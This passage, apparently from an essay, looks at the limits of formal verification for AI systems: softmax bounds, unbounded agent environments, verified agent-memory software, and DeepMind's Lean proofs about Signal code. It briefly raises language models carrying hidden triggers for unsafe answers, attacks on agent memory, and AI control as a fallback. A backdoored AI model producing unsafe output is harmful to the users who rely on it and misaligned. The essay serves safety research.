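This formula is the *softmax*. Enough splitting makes the bound on a ReLU exact, because a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, but the softmax is curved everywhere, so splitting can tighten its bound without ever making it exact. The weights also depend on one another. Suppose two positions have scores between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both positions hold the value 1, their weighted average is exactly 1. A tool that stores the weights as separate ranges gets [0.24, 1.76], for the same reason that interval arithmetic failed on the running example.

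Better relaxations keep some of this dependence, but a large model repeats the operation through dozens of layers. The only entry for transformers in the survey's table of methods covers single decisions, and Marzari and colleagues mark it as not ready for reinforcement learning policies.

Language models also usually apply a softmax to their output, which gives every token a probability above zero. An agent that samples from all tokens could therefore write any text, however well it was trained. Its worst-case reachable set contains every possible message, so computing that set exactly would be no more useful than bounding it loosely. A guarantee would have to limit the probability of harmful text, or apply to an agent that always picks its top-scoring token.

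A general AI agent also has no plant equation, because its surroundings include websites, other software and people. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided modelling the internet by allowing any network response their scenario permitted. For a language-model agent, this would mean allowing any text that a user or web page could supply. The proof would then cover every hidden trigger in text, as a worst-case guarantee requires, but no current tool can bound a large model's behaviour over so many inputs.

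The software around the model is easier to verify than the model itself. *PerMIT* (2026) presents a system that protects the memory an agent keeps between tasks. Its machine-checked proofs for a single user hold for arbitrary agent strategies, so they don't need to bound the network. One theorem shows that, under its stated conditions, the agent's operations and replies are the same across runs with different attacks. Like a bound over all permitted policies, this guarantee holds however the network changes. The guarantee does not stop an agent from causing harm through actions the software permits, such as giving a user bad advice.

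### Proofs about systems in use

Critics also point to the lack of existing examples. Drones and DNA synthesisers do not come with proofs that they cannot cause harm, although such proofs would be valuable even without AI. The closest example above is the wheeled robot that, on two tasks, stayed inside the set that Nath and colleagues computed.

There are better precedents in software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, cites HACMS in explaining why the programme would widen its scope from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. HACMS, a US defence research programme, had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. Safeguarded AI also cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI, because general models were improving so quickly, and moved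 the £18 million to tools. One possible demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use.

A year later, Google DeepMind verified parts of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced the result on 10 November, and Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe the method:

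1. People and AI agents wrote down the required security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.
2. They also defined in Lean what each machine instruction does to the processor and its memory.
3. AI agents searched for proofs that the compiled program has the required properties.
4. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepted only those that were correct for the approved specification.

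The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Among other things, the proofs show that someone who breaks into a device cannot read earlier messages, and that the protocol can restore security afterwards. The work took four weeks, while the researchers say in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. The researchers also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved each version insecure.

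The proof covers a small test program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one messages, not the whole app, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It leaves out key generation and assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that Signal's own earlier verification work made the analysis faster, and that Google has not disclosed the cost. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), which covers a separate project, estimates that AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of code on average, though the cost varies widely.

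Errors can remain in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, found thirteen vulnerabilities in two partly formally verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those had caused decryption failures in Signal. DeepMind closes part of this gap by verifying the compiled program rather than only the protocol's design.

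### What cheaper proofs leave open

As with certificates, the result depends only on the final check, so AI can take over the search for a proof. People still have to trust the specification and the model. For Signal, the model is a set of rules for machine instructions that manufacturers build processors to follow. A processor can be faulty, but its intended behaviour is exactly defined.

A proof about the braking car cannot show whether its equations match how the real car brakes, because roads and tyres are not built to match equations. AI agents might prove much more about the car, and might even find certificates that current tools miss, but this limit would remain. Kohli and Chaudhuri hope to extend their method to medical devices and power grids. For an insulin pump, a proof about the software could show that the pump delivers the dose its program calculates. Proving that this dose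 suits the patient would also require a model of the patient's body.

A language model's arithmetic is also exactly defined, so the lack of a physical model isn't the only obstacle to proving its answers safe. Signal's designers chose each part of the protocol for a reason, and a proof can use those reasons. Training produces billions of weights without any such explanation, so anyone trying to prove the model's answers safe would have to discover why they are safe, if they are. Proving that the software multiplies the weights correctly would be much easier, but the same proof would hold for a model with a hidden trigger for unsafe answers.

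The specification objection also matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the research team as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The team spent most of its effort on specifications, even though cryptographers have spent decades defining what a secure message is. No comparable definition exists for a harmless answer from a general assistant.

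In an interview reported in January 2026 in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple said that economic pressure makes it unlikely that researchers will learn to guarantee the reliability of advanced AI before people depend on it. Dalrymple thinks the next best option is to control these systems and limit the damage they can do.
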